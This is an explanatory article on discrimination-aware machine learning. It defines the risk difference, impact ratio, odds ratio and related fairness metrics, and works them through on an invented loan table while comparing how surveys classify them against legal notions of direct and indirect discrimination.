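# Risk difference and other group-fairness metrics as constraints on trained classifiers

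## What discrimination-aware learning is

Discrimination-aware learning is the part of machine learning that trains predictive models under a limit on how differently they treat groups of people. The model is usually a classifier, a rule that a computer fits to past cases and then applies to new ones. A bank might fit a classifier to its old loan files. Each file holds an applicant's features, such as income, occupation and address, and a label, such as "approved" or "refused". The classifier then predicts the label for each new applicant.

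The favourable decision is the outcome people want, such as being granted a loan or offered an interview. Anti-discrimination laws in many countries list characteristics, including sex and race, on which a lender or employer may not discriminate. Machine-learning researchers call such a characteristic a protected (or sensitive) attribute, and the people at risk of discrimination the protected group. Early papers called the field discrimination-aware data mining. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, preferred the term "fairness", partly because data miners already used "discrimination" to mean classification.

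### The gap between two groups

A fourfold table, which counts people by group and by decision, is enough to compute the simplest measures. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) defines a collection of measures on such tables. The table below is an invented example with 1,000 loan applicants.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
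| Protected group | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Unprotected group | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The share of a group that receives the favourable decision is its selection rate. For the protected group it is 120/400, or 30%, and for everyone else 300/600, or 50%. Subtracting the protected group's rate from the other gives the risk difference:

0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, apply this subtraction to both the labels in a dataset and a classifier's predictions, which shows whether training widened or narrowed the gap. The number measures only outcomes, so whether a gap of 0.20 is unlawful depends on facts outside the table, above all why the lender refused the 280.

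### Why removing the protected attribute is not enough

A learning algorithm fits its rule to whatever labels it receives. If loan officers used to refuse good applicants from a minority, the records contain those refusals, and a rule that reproduces them will look accurate. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, describe employers who keep pregnant women out of certain jobs. Their records show a strong association between pregnancy and rejection, and an algorithm trained on them learns this malpractice as a general rule.

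Deleting the protected attribute before training doesn't prevent discrimination when other features carry the same information. The standard illustration is redlining, named after the practice of drawing red lines on a map around neighbourhoods where many minority residents lived. Banks refused loans to people inside the lines. Race was not formally part of the decision, but most of the applicants refused were non-white.

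Ruggieri and his co-authors use made-up figures to show how a rule about a postcode can have the effect of a rule about race. Suppose that loan records without any racial data put 25% of New York applicants in the bad-credit class, but 95% of those from neighbourhood 10451. Census data show that 80% of the people in that neighbourhood are black. If the same share holds among applicants, 80 of every 100 applicants from there are black, and only five of the 100 are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all five are black, the other 75 black applicants are in it. So at least 94% or so of the neighbourhood's black applicants are in the bad-credit class, about 3.7 times the rate for the city.

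Researchers have measured the same effect on real data, and a handful of public datasets recur throughout this work. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, describe three of the oldest:

- Adult, also called Census Income, holds 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.
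- German credit holds 1,000 bank customers from 1973–1975, labelled as good or bad risks.
- The Dutch census data hold 60,420 people from 2001, and the task is to predict whether a person has a high-level or a low-level occupation.

Kamiran and Calders trained two decision trees on each of them, one with the protected attribute and one without. A decision tree is a classifier built from a sequence of yes-or-no questions. The risk differences in the trees' predictions, in percentage points, were as follows.

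| Dataset | Attribute kept | Attribute removed |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Adult | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Dutch census | 34.91 | 17.92 |

Removing the protected attribute halved the gap in the Dutch data but had no effect on Adult. One likely reason is that Adult records a person's family relationship, with "husband" and "wife" among the values, so a learner can still recover the sex of many married people. Deleting every feature that correlates with the protected attribute would remove more of this information, but Le Quy and colleagues warn that it may make the data much less useful for prediction.

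Training can enlarge a disparity in the data, by an amount that depends partly on the learning algorithm. In the Adult dataset, about 30% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, a difference of 0.19. Kamishima and his co-authors recount an experiment in which Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer trained naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, on these data. The gap in its predictions was about 0.34, and still 0.28 after they removed the sex attribute. Kamishima's group attributes the increase to learners favouring simple patterns and discarding rare ones, in this case high-income women. A decision tree, by contrast, produced a gap slightly smaller than the one in the data.

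Adult is also an unusual test because of its $50,000 income cut-off. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the dataset to its source and found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but the 88th for black people and the 89th for women. Almost all the black and female records therefore carry the unfavourable label. When they moved the cut-off to about $25,000, equalising selection rates reduced accuracy much more than at $50,000. Their replacement, Folktables, has five prediction tasks (income, public health insurance, change of address, employment and commuting time) based on a large US census survey, covering all fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. Researchers have been slow to switch. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) lists 48 studies that used Adult and 37 that used German credit, and according to *When Post-Processing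 Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), most evaluations still use one dataset at a time.

### Direct, indirect and statistical discrimination

In law, direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone else in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute, as when a restaurant refuses to serve Roma people. Indirect discrimination arises from a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The closely related terms in US law are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

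Whether a rule is indirectly discriminatory depends heavily on its justification. Romei and Ruggieri (2013), in *A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis*, contrast two hiring rules. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US case, the employer required a high-school diploma for unskilled work that did not require literacy, which excluded most black applicants. A haulage firm that requires a truck-driving licence also excludes more women than men, but it needs people who can drive trucks. A rule that disadvantages a group is typically presumed to be indirectly discriminatory, and the employer or lender must then give an objective reason for it.

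*A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives one condition for a classifier to avoid direct discrimination and another for it to avoid indirect discrimination. The first, a twin test, is that two people who differ only in the protected attribute must receive the same prediction. The second is that predictions may differ between groups only as far as non-protected characteristics justify. A redlining bank passes the twin test because it refuses everyone in the neighbourhood alike, but it fails the second condition.

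Removing the protected attribute s from a model makes the prediction ŷ independent of s given the remaining features x, but does not make ŷ independent of s overall. For example, if x includes a postcode that correlates with race and affects the prediction, then predictions also correlate with race, even though the model never receives race as an input.

Direct and indirect discrimination describe the form of an act or rule. Economists use a third term, statistical discrimination, for a theory of why decision makers treat groups unequally even when they bear no ill will. Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the theory in the early 1970s. An employer cannot observe how productive an applicant will be, so the employer uses the average for the applicant's group instead. This may be rational, but it can still be direct discrimination if the employer uses race or sex openly, or indirect discrimination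 if the employer uses a postcode as a proxy for either.

Kamiran and Calders describe a bank in this position. Whether relatives would help a borrower who lost a job affects the risk of the loan, but the bank cannot see it. If family support varies with ethnicity, a model that uses ethnicity will predict default better, and the bank will earn more by breaking the law. They also cite a European Court of Justice ruling from March 2011 that motor insurers could no longer charge women less from December 2012, even though male drivers have more accidents. A learner that minimises prediction error uses any group average that helps, as the unprejudiced lender does. Better data will not change this, because the averages may be correct.

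### From finding discrimination to preventing it

Computer scientists first treated the problem as one of detection. In *Discrimination aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) searched records for discriminatory classification rules, such as "if the applicant has these features, the decision is usually this". Their method compares the same rule with and without the protected characteristic. In an example they gave later, 25% of New York applicants fall in the bad-credit class, compared with 75% of black New York applicants. Adding race to the rule triples the rate, so an analyst who had set the limit at three would flag it. The 2008 paper tested the method on German credit data and showed that deleting the protected attributes does not guarantee protection against discrimination when someone can use outside knowledge, such as a census.

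The aim then moved from exposing past discrimination to training models that would not repeat it. In *Classifying without discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders changed a small number of labels in a biased dataset and then trained an ordinary classifier on the result. Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010) presented methods that change the classifier itself.

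### The training problem

Ordinary training looks for the classifier that makes the smallest loss, where loss is a score for wrong predictions. Discrimination-aware training looks for the smallest loss among those classifiers whose gap between groups stays within a limit. In symbols:

minimise L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)  subject to  |M(f)| ≤ τ

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of the i-th of n people, and ℓ is the loss on one prediction. M is the chosen metric, such as the risk difference or a ratio. The tolerance τ is the largest gap the constraint allows. With the risk difference and τ = 0.05, selection rates may differ by at most five percentage points. Setting τ = 0 requires equal rates, which is called demographic parity, and τ = 1 allows any gap. Because the constraint uses the absolute value, a gap larger than τ in favour of the protected group also violates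 it. Kamiran and Calders instead kept the sign, so they rank a classifier that reverses the gap as less discriminatory than one that closes it.

The loss compares predictions with the recorded labels, which is awkward when those labels result from discrimination. Kamiran and Calders concede that insisting on accuracy is debatable in that case, but they keep accuracy as a goal because any alternative would require guessing which labels are wrong.

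The constraint also seems paradoxical, because computing M requires the protected attribute, which a cautious bank would delete. Žliobaitė answers that a learner without access to the attribute cannot control the gap and would avoid discrimination only by luck. On this view, the attribute may be used in training as long as the finished model does not need it to decide on an applicant.

### Before, during and after training

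Methods differ in which part of the learning process they change. Pre-processing methods change the training data but not the learner. In Kamiran and Calders' example of ten job applicants, four of five men and two of five women were successful, a gap of 0.40 in success rates. Their "massaging" method ranks the applicants by predicted chance of success, then relabels the highest-ranked unsuccessful woman as successful and the lowest-ranked successful man as unsuccessful. Each group then has three successes. Reweighing, a gentler variant, keeps the labels but changes how much each record counts. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants succeeded, so successful women would make up 30% of the records if sex and success were unrelated. They actually make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. By the same reasoning, each successful man gets a weight of 0.75.

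Pre-processing works with almost any learner, but removing discrimination from the training data does not ensure that the predictions will be free of it. On the Adult dataset, a related method that duplicates and drops borderline records reduced the decision tree's gap from 16.48 points to 3.32 but did not eliminate it.

In-processing methods build the limit into the optimisation during training. The 2012 method of Kamishima and colleagues adds a penalty to the usual loss that grows with the statistical dependence between the prediction and the protected attribute, and a parameter sets the penalty's weight. In-processing follows the constrained problem above most literally, though a penalty discourages a gap without fixing its maximum in advance.

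Post-processing adjusts a trained model or its outputs. One of Calders and Verwer's methods fits a separate naive Bayes model to each group and then corrects the two models. *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2017) describes the correction in detail. As long as the unprotected group has the higher selection rate, the algorithm compares the total number of favourable predictions with the number of favourable labels in the original data. If there are fewer favourable predictions, it slightly raises the model's count of favourable cases in the protected group. Otherwise, it raises the count of unfavourable cases in the other group. It then recomputes the predictions and repeats.

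The procedure is attractive because it acts directly on the gap between groups in the final decisions. But it has to know each new applicant's group, so two applicants who differ only in group may get different decisions. Under Žliobaitė's twin test, this is direct discrimination, even though its purpose is to remove indirect discrimination. For this reason, Kamiran and Calders use the protected attribute in their main experiments only while training the classifier.

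## Deciding which kind of discrimination to constrain: how surveys sort the metrics

A constraint limits only what its metric measures. A lender who caps the risk difference may still refuse one applicant and approve another who differs only in race. Redlining can also continue even if the lender treats similar applicants alike. The lender therefore has to decide what the constraint should prevent before choosing a metric or a tolerance. In *How is fairness measured in practice?*, Putman, Lewis and Rudoler found 144 mathematically distinct fairness metrics in 312 articles.

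Legislation does not settle which kind of discrimination to constrain. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU's AI Act requires examining the data behind high-risk systems for possible bias but does not specify how to measure it. Surveys help by sorting the metrics into families, but they use different sorting principles, and only some of the families correspond to a kind of discrimination defined in law.

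### Presence, magnitude and spread

Žliobaitė's survey covers measures from data mining and machine learning, plus some from other fields that researchers could adapt. It sorts them into four types, roughly in the order they came into use: statistical tests, absolute measures, conditional measures and structural measures. Each type describes a different aspect of the problem, so Žliobaitė does not present them as competing options.

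A statistical test indicates whether discrimination is present. The analyst assumes that both groups have the same chance of approval, then calculates how often luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one. In the invented loan table, the gap of 0.20 is about 6.5 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), above the usual cut-off of about 2. With the same approval rates but only 50 applicants, the gap would be about 1.5 standard errors from zero, and the analyst could not rule out chance. Žliobaitė warns that a test does not show how large a gap is, and that failing to find discrimination does not prove its absence. The test result is also a poor target for a constraint, because it depends on the number of people as well as on how the classifier treats them.

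Absolute measures indicate the magnitude of the difference between groups. The risk difference is one of them, and Žliobaitė lists several others:

- The impact ratio divides the protected group's selection rate by the other group's.
- The elift ratio compares a group's selection rate with the rate for everyone.
- The odds ratio compares the number of people approved for each person refused.
- Mutual information is the amount that a person's group reveals about the decision.
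- The area under the curve is the chance that a random member of the unprotected group has a better outcome than a random member of the protected group.
- Balanced residuals compare a model's average errors, to show whether its predictions fall short of the recorded outcomes more often for one group.

Apart from balanced residuals, these measures use only each person's group and outcome. They treat everyone as equally deserving, so any gap counts as discrimination, whatever its explanation. Žliobaitė therefore recommends them mainly as building blocks for other measures.

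Conditional measures show how much of the gap between groups legitimate characteristics don't explain. Suppose immigrants have a lower acceptance rate than natives partly because fewer of them have a degree. An analyst can compare immigrants and natives with the same education and count only the gap that remains. The "unexplained difference" does this by subtracting the explained part from the risk difference. Propensity methods estimate how likely each person is to belong to the protected group given their other features, then measure the gap among people with similar estimates.

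Structural measures indicate what share of people discrimination affects. In situation testing, the analyst takes each refused member of the protected group, finds the most similar people inside and outside that group, and compares how often the two sets of neighbours were accepted. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the person counts as a victim of discrimination. Consistency, a related measure, is how closely each person's decision matches the decisions for the most similar people in either group.

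Žliobaitė assigns tests, absolute measures and conditional measures to indirect discrimination. Structural measures can address both direct and indirect discrimination, although researchers introduced them to find the direct kind. This classification follows from the legal definitions. Indirect discrimination is a disadvantage to a group, which an analyst finds by comparing groups, while direct discrimination is worse treatment of a person, which an analyst finds by comparing individuals.

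### The same gap in different studies

Romei and Ruggieri cover a wider field, fifty years of work in law, economics, statistics and computer science, and they sort studies instead of metrics. They divide the studies mainly by how researchers collect data. Observational studies use existing records of people's decisions, while experimental and quasi-experimental studies control, to differing degrees, the factors that might affect a decision. A further class, knowledge discovery, contains the data-mining work. Most studies are observational, so Romei and Ruggieri divide these again by setting: labour economics, social profiling, credit and consumer markets, and everything else.

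This division matters because the same number can be strong or weak evidence. A gap of 0.20 in a bank's files may reflect differences in income, but the same gap between pairs of trained testers, matched on everything except race, is much harder to explain without discrimination. Situation testing began as such an experiment. Carey and Wu's *The Fairness Field Guide* describes it as a legal practice in which investigators put similar people from different groups in the same situation and compare how others treat them. The data-mining version replaces the matched partner with the nearest neighbours in a database, so it can match people only on recorded features. A classifier trained on old loan files has the same limitation.

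### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Most of the recent surveys use a scheme from *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan. The scheme sorts group metrics by the statistical relationship they require between the protected attribute, the true label and the prediction. Its three criteria are as follows for a lender that uses a classifier to predict repayment and approves everyone predicted to repay.

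- Independence means that predictions are unrelated to group membership. Both groups have the same approval rate, which is demographic parity.
- Separation means that predictions are unrelated to group membership among people with the same true label. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and so do applicants who would default. This is equalised odds.
- Sufficiency means that true labels are unrelated to group membership among people with the same prediction. Approved applicants are equally likely to repay in both groups, for instance, which is called predictive parity.

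The loan table records decisions but not repayments, so an analyst could use it to check independence but neither of the other criteria.

Carey and Wu use this scheme but also group metrics by the data they need (predictions alone, predictions with true labels, or predicted probabilities with true labels) and by the theory of equal opportunity that supports them. They link independence and separation to John Rawls's view that people of equal talent and motivation should have equal prospects. They link sufficiency to luck egalitarianism, the view that people's choices should affect their outcomes but their circumstances should not.

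Even with precise definitions, the surveys do not always agree on where a metric belongs. *Fairness in machine learning*, a compact survey from April 2026 by de Bodt, Mulders and colleagues, lists 19 notions of fairness. One is treatment equality, which requires the ratio of wrongful refusals to wrongful approvals to be the same for each group. De Bodt and colleagues assign it to no criterion, but Carey and Wu put it under separation. Both surveys put equal overall accuracy under independence, whereas Grazioso and colleagues give accuracy its own class. Their classification is better, because a lender could satisfy independence by approving 40% of each group and still judge one group far more accurately than the other.

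None of the three criteria is a legal category. Independence comes closest to the comparison of group outcomes in an indirect discrimination case. Separation compares error rates across groups, and a group that is wrongly refused more often could also argue that a rule puts it at a disadvantage.

### Groups, individuals and subgroups

Other surveys sort by who is being compared. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) adapts a scheme by Castelnovo and colleagues that separates group metrics from individual ones. It adds a class for metrics that handle several protected attributes at once, and another for inequality measures, such as the Theil index, that apply to both groups and individuals. Its fifth class, utility metrics, contains general-purpose quantities, such as accuracy and the number of false positives, from which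 a programmer can build a fairness metric.

Metrics that cover several attributes address a problem that Michael Kearns and co-authors call fairness gerrymandering. If a lender has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women as applicants, and approves every black man and every white woman but nobody else, its approval rate is 50% for men, women, black people and white people. The lender would satisfy separate constraints on sex and race, even though no black woman can get a loan. Lawyers call discrimination on a specific combination of grounds intersectional. A subgroup metric compares the combinations, but their number grows quickly with each added attribute, and many contain too few people for a reliable estimate.

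Individual metrics are based on the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that pursue this principle and group fairness together, and argues that the two are often mathematically incompatible. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores above 600. Applicants with nearly equal scores mostly get the same decision, but if the protected group has lower scores on average, its approval rate will probably be lower too. Using a cut-off of 560 for that group would narrow the gap, but two applicants from different groups who both score 580 would then get different decisions.

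The philosopher Reuben Binns, whom Carey and Wu quote, replies that the conflict comes from unstated assumptions, not from the principles. Someone has to decide what makes two people similar, and that decision can take past disadvantage into account. If a score of 560 from an applicant with fewer opportunities shows the same merit as 600 from someone else, separate cut-offs treat similar people alike. The conflict is real once the lender has chosen a measure of similarity but, as Binns points out, the data don't determine that choice. A court might still regard separate cut-offs as direct discrimination.

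### Causal metrics

All the metrics so far describe patterns in data. Causal metrics also need a model of what produced the patterns, usually a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In *Reconciling Statistical and Causal Metrics of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Criscuolo, Martinenghi and Huang divide metrics mainly into statistical and causal. They reviewed 29 papers, including Verma and Rubin's *Fairness definitions explained* (2018), which covers both kinds, and took their overview of causal metrics from a survey by Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi. From this review they built a decision tree that leads a user through a series of questions to one of 19 metrics. The first question is whether past decisions are relevant. They have not yet tested the tree in real applications.

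A causal diagram of lending might contain three routes from race to the decision. A direct arrow represents direct discrimination, and a route through postcode represents redlining. A route through income may be legitimate if the lender needs to know whether applicants can afford the loan. The total causal effect of race combines all three routes, while a path-specific effect covers only those the analyst selects.

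Carey and Wu explain path-specific effects with hypothetical changes. The direct effect is how decisions for the protected group would change if the lender believed the group's members belonged to the other group. The indirect effect is how those decisions would change if the members' redlining attributes, such as postcode, took the values they would have had in the other group. Suppose a model of the invented lender predicts that approvals among the protected group's 400 members would rise from 120 to 140 after the first change, and from 120 to 152 after the second. The direct effect is then 20/400 = 0.05 and the indirect effect is 32/400 = 0.08.

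The remaining 0.07 of the gap isn't necessarily due to income, because effects along different routes may depend on one another and so don't always add up. For example, the lender might hold race against applicants only in certain postcodes. When nothing in the model influences the protected attribute and the analyst includes every route, the path-specific effect equals the risk difference. Carey and Wu therefore describe path-specific effects as an extension of the risk difference that separates direct from indirect discrimination.

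Causal metrics match the law most closely, since an analyst can measure each kind of discrimination separately and leave out a justified route. But the causal diagram depends on knowledge of how lending works, and Criscuolo and colleagues note that several diagrams may fit the same data equally well. Two experts could then attribute the same gap to different kinds of discrimination. Treating income as a legitimate route but not postcode is also still a legal and moral judgement.

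The term "counterfactual" covers two different requirements. In the version Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe, the analyst changes a person's protected attribute, leaves every other feature alone and checks that the prediction stays about the same. This is essentially Žliobaitė's twin test, which a redlining bank passes. Criscuolo and her co-authors use a stricter definition, under which the prediction must not depend on anything the protected attribute influences. A decision based on postcode therefore fails if race affects where people live.

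### Matching metrics to kinds of discrimination

Taken together, the surveys suggest the following matches. The rows for indirect discrimination differ in how they handle justification.

| What the constraint should prevent | Metric family | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination against individuals | Structural measures, such as situation testing | Žliobaitė |
| Direct discrimination, given a causal model | Effect along the direct route; comparison of people matched on the causes of the decision | Carey and Wu; Criscuolo and colleagues |
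| Group disadvantage, before any justification | Absolute measures, such as the risk difference and impact ratio | Žliobaitė |
| Group disadvantage that accepted reasons do not explain | Conditional measures, such as the unexplained difference | Žliobaitė; Grazioso and colleagues |
| Indirect discrimination through named proxies | Effects along routes through redlining attributes | Carey and Wu |
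| Intersectional discrimination | Subgroup metrics | Grazioso and colleagues; Das and colleagues |

### Risk difference and consistency in each scheme

The schemes' disagreements are easier to see with two metrics that measure very different things. Not every survey mentions consistency by name, so some placements here are inferred from a scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | Sorted by | Risk difference | Consistency |
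|---|---|---|---|
| Žliobaitė | What the number indicates | Absolute, for indirect discrimination | Structural, for direct or indirect discrimination |
| Romei and Ruggieri | How researchers collect data | No fixed class | No fixed class |
| Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan | Relation between group, label and prediction | Independence | Outside the scheme |
| Das and colleagues | Who is compared | Group | Individual |
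| Criscuolo and colleagues | Whether the metric needs a causal model | Statistical | Statistical |

Das and colleagues classify the two metrics as opposites, but Criscuolo and colleagues group them together because an analyst can compute both without a causal model. Situation testing is statistical when the analyst matches people on all their recorded features, but causal in a version that Criscuolo's group calls individual direct discrimination, which matches people only on features that directly cause the decision and weights each feature by the size of its effect.

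Two metrics in the same class can disagree. Žliobaitė gives an extreme case, illustrated here with the loan example. Suppose all 400 protected applicants live in one district and the bank refuses every one of them, while the other 600 live elsewhere and all get loans. The risk difference is 1, its maximum. If location is the only feature, each applicant's nearest neighbours live in the same district and received the same decision, so consistency is also 1, a perfect score. A constraint on consistency alone would therefore accept a classifier that a constraint on the risk difference would reject at any tolerance below 1.

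### Group metrics are not a test for indirect discrimination

People often equate group metrics with indirect discrimination and individual metrics with direct discrimination. Grazioso and colleagues accept that group metrics resemble the comparisons made in indirect discrimination cases, but they warn that the two are not equivalent. Discrimination can be present when selection rates are equal and absent when they differ.

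The loan table shows why. The protected group would need 80 more approvals to match everyone else's 50% approval rate, and the risk difference is 0.20 whatever the reason for the gap. If a loan officer refused those 80 people because of their race, the gap results from direct discrimination. If an unjustified postcode rule excluded them, the discrimination is indirect. If they could not afford the loans, the gap may not be discriminatory.

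A gap of zero does not rule out discrimination either. An officer could refuse 50 qualified members of the protected group out of prejudice and approve 50 unqualified ones to keep the total unchanged. Romei and Ruggieri describe a related practice called tokenism, in which an employer hires a few members of a minority to give a false appearance of inclusiveness.

Individual metrics do not isolate direct discrimination either, because the features that define similarity determine which kind of discrimination they can detect. In the example of the two districts, consistency would be perfect even if the bank had openly refused people because of their race, since no applicant has a near neighbour from the other group. If the analyst matches applicants on income instead of location, redlining shows up as unequal treatment of similar people.

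Decision makers can also manipulate comparisons between individuals. A bank practises what Romei and Ruggieri call reverse tokenism when it refuses loans to a few well-qualified members of the majority. If a qualified immigrant complains about a refusal, the bank can point to an equally qualified local it also turned down. Situation testing may be vulnerable to this if those few people are among the complainant's nearest neighbours.

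The largest difference between the metrics and the law is that the law allows a disparity to be justified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which concerned a diploma requirement, Carey and Wu put the selection rates at 6% for black employees and 58% for white employees. The same disparity would have been lawful if the job had really required a diploma.

Conditional metrics partly account for justification, because the analyst chooses which characteristics may explain a gap. Grazioso's group compares this choice with the legal test of objective justification, but the metric cannot show that the choice is right. If an analyst treats postcode as a legitimate reason and compares only applicants from the same area, the result no longer shows the gap that redlining creates.

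Direct discrimination is less open to argument, because EU law allows only specific exceptions, such as hiring a man to play a male character in a film. But a classifier that never uses the protected attribute does not necessarily comply with the law. US law on disparate treatment depends on intent, and Alice Xiang and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, whose work Carey and Wu discuss, object that intent is a human characteristic that the absence of a variable cannot represent.

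Constraining the risk difference limits group disadvantage, whatever its cause. This may prevent some direct and indirect discrimination, but it may also forbid differences that a court would accept.

### Which metrics people use

Reviews of practice suggest that researchers seldom make this choice explicitly. Putman and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed articles from 2015 to March 2025 that assessed the fairness of predictions on real-world data. The median article used three metrics. About 80% of the 989 uses involved metrics such as equalised odds, which are based on a confusion matrix, the table that counts a classifier's correct and incorrect predictions. The risk difference, under the name statistical parity difference, was also among the most common metrics.

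Three-quarters of the articles justified their metrics only by citing earlier work that had used them, and fewer than 5% offered evidence that a metric suited the situation. Fourteen of the 312 articles cited a specific law or policy to support their overall approach to fairness. No article involved the people the algorithm made predictions about, and only two involved the people who would use it. Putman and his co-authors mention the danger of "fairness washing", where a developer calculates many metrics and reports only the flattering ones. Choosing in advance which kind of discrimination to constrain would make this harder.

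Das and colleagues looked at public code instead of publications and found 204 GitHub projects that used at least one of 13 fairness libraries. Most were tutorials or experiments, but 60 addressed real-world problems such as credit approval and keeping patients in care. Of these, 83.3% used utility metrics, 16.7% used group metrics directly, and none used individual or subgroup metrics. The figure for utility metrics is hard to interpret because programmers can also use them to measure group gaps, by computing accuracy or false positives separately for each group. The absence of individual metrics is easier to interpret, and it matches the judgement of Benítez-Peña and colleagues that they remain rare in real-world systems. Individual metrics have been less common in applied work because it is difficult to define similarity between people, whereas a group metric requires little more than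 each person's group and outcome.

Metrics that compare groups are common in the published work and public code, but those designed to find direct discrimination against individuals are scarce. Neither review covers the private systems of banks and employers. Developers may not have intended the imbalance. Das and his co-authors also analysed 4,212 posts from the libraries' discussion pages and found that programmers struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own application.

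## Measuring the gap in decisions: risk difference, ratios and odds

The four counts in the loan table are enough to compute the risk difference, the impact ratio and several related metrics. Metrics that compare the two groups' rates always show the same group doing worse, but they can give very different sizes for the gap. A classifier may therefore satisfy a limit on one metric and violate a limit on another.

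### Contrasts between refusal rates

Let p₁ be the refusal rate of the protected group, p₂ that of the unprotected group and p the overall rate. In the loan table, p₁ = 280/400 = 0.70, p₂ = 300/600 = 0.50 and p = 580/1,000 = 0.58. *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2012) defines seven measures from these rates.

| Metric | Formula | Loan table | Value if there is no gap |
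|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₂ | 0.20 | 0 |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₂ | 1.4 | 1 |
| Impact ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Odds ratio | p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₂(1 − p₁)] | 2.33 | 1 |
| Extended difference | p₁ − p | 0.12 | 0 |
| Extended ratio | p₁ / p | 1.21 | 1 |
| Extended chance | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p) | 0.71 | 1 |

Most of the names come from medical statistics, where the risk is that of falling ill. Here the risk is that of a refusal.

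The risk difference is the same whether the analyst counts refusals (0.70 − 0.50) or approvals (0.50 − 0.30). The ratio depends on which outcome the analyst counts. The lender refuses the protected group 1.4 times as often as the other group and approves it 0.6 times as often, and the analyst can't calculate one ratio from the other without knowing the rates.

The protected group has 280/120 = 2.33 refusals for each approval and the other group has 300/300 = 1, so the odds ratio is 2.33. This equals the risk ratio divided by the impact ratio, 1.4/0.6. Counting approvals per refusal gives the reciprocal, 1/2.33 = 0.43. Žliobaitė attributes the popularity of the odds ratio to its link with logistic regression, a classifier that models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of features. Raising e to the power of the weight on group membership gives an odds ratio.

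The extended measures compare the protected group with the average for all applicants. Since that average includes the group's own refusals, the gap looks smaller. The extended difference is the risk difference multiplied by the unprotected group's share of applicants, here 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. If the protected group made up 90% of applicants and the refusal rates stayed the same, the difference would be 0.02. A fixed limit on the extended difference is therefore very loose when the protected group is a large majority.

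### Normalised difference, mutual information and AUC

The number of approvals limits how large the risk difference can be. If the lender gave all 420 loans to the unprotected group, its approval rate would be 420/600 = 70% and the protected group's would be zero, so the largest possible gap is 0.70. Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, proposed dividing the risk difference by this maximum, which is

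d_max = min( P(approved)/P(unprotected), P(refused)/P(protected) ) = min(0.42/0.60, 0.58/0.40) = 0.70

The second term is smaller when there are more approvals than unprotected applicants. The most one-sided lender then approves every unprotected applicant and refuses only protected ones. In the loan table, the normalised difference is 0.20/0.70 = 0.29, so the gap is 29% of the largest gap possible with 420 approvals.

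Mutual information measures how far the four cells of the table depart from their expected values if group and decision were unrelated. In that case, approved members of the protected group would make up 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of applicants, but they make up 12%. The formula sums p(s,y) log [p(s,y)/(p(s)p(y))] over the cells, where s is the group and y the decision. For the loan table, this gives 0.029 bits, or 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is so low partly because mutual information grows roughly with the square of a small gap. Mutual information also has no sign, so it cannot show which group is worse off.

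The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random unprotected applicant gets a better decision than a random protected one, with ties counted as half. The lender approves the unprotected applicant and refuses the protected one with probability 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. They receive the same decision with probability 0.50, half of which is 0.25, so the AUC is 0.60. For yes-or-no decisions, the AUC equals 0.5 plus half the risk difference, so a limit on one is equivalent to a limit on the other. The AUC adds information only when outcomes are numbers, such as interest rates or credit scores.

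All these metrics except mutual information compare two groups at a time. With four ethnic groups, an analyst could compare every pair (six comparisons), each group with all the others together (four), or each group with a reference group (three). Based on conversations with legal experts, Žliobaitė recommends reporting the largest result.

### Names and signs

The risk difference has many names, including mean difference, discrimination score, statistical parity difference, demographic parity difference and absolute risk reduction. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) calls it demographic disparity. These synonyms are a nuisance, but a name with two meanings can lead to a wrong result:

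- "Selection rate" can also mean the ratio of the two groups' selection rates, as it does in the work of Pedreschi and colleagues.
- "Disparate impact" is a doctrine in US law, and in *Beyond Internal Data* it is the impact ratio.
- "Demographic parity" is normally a requirement, but *Access Denied* (2025), a study of data access for audits, gives it as another name for the size of the gap.
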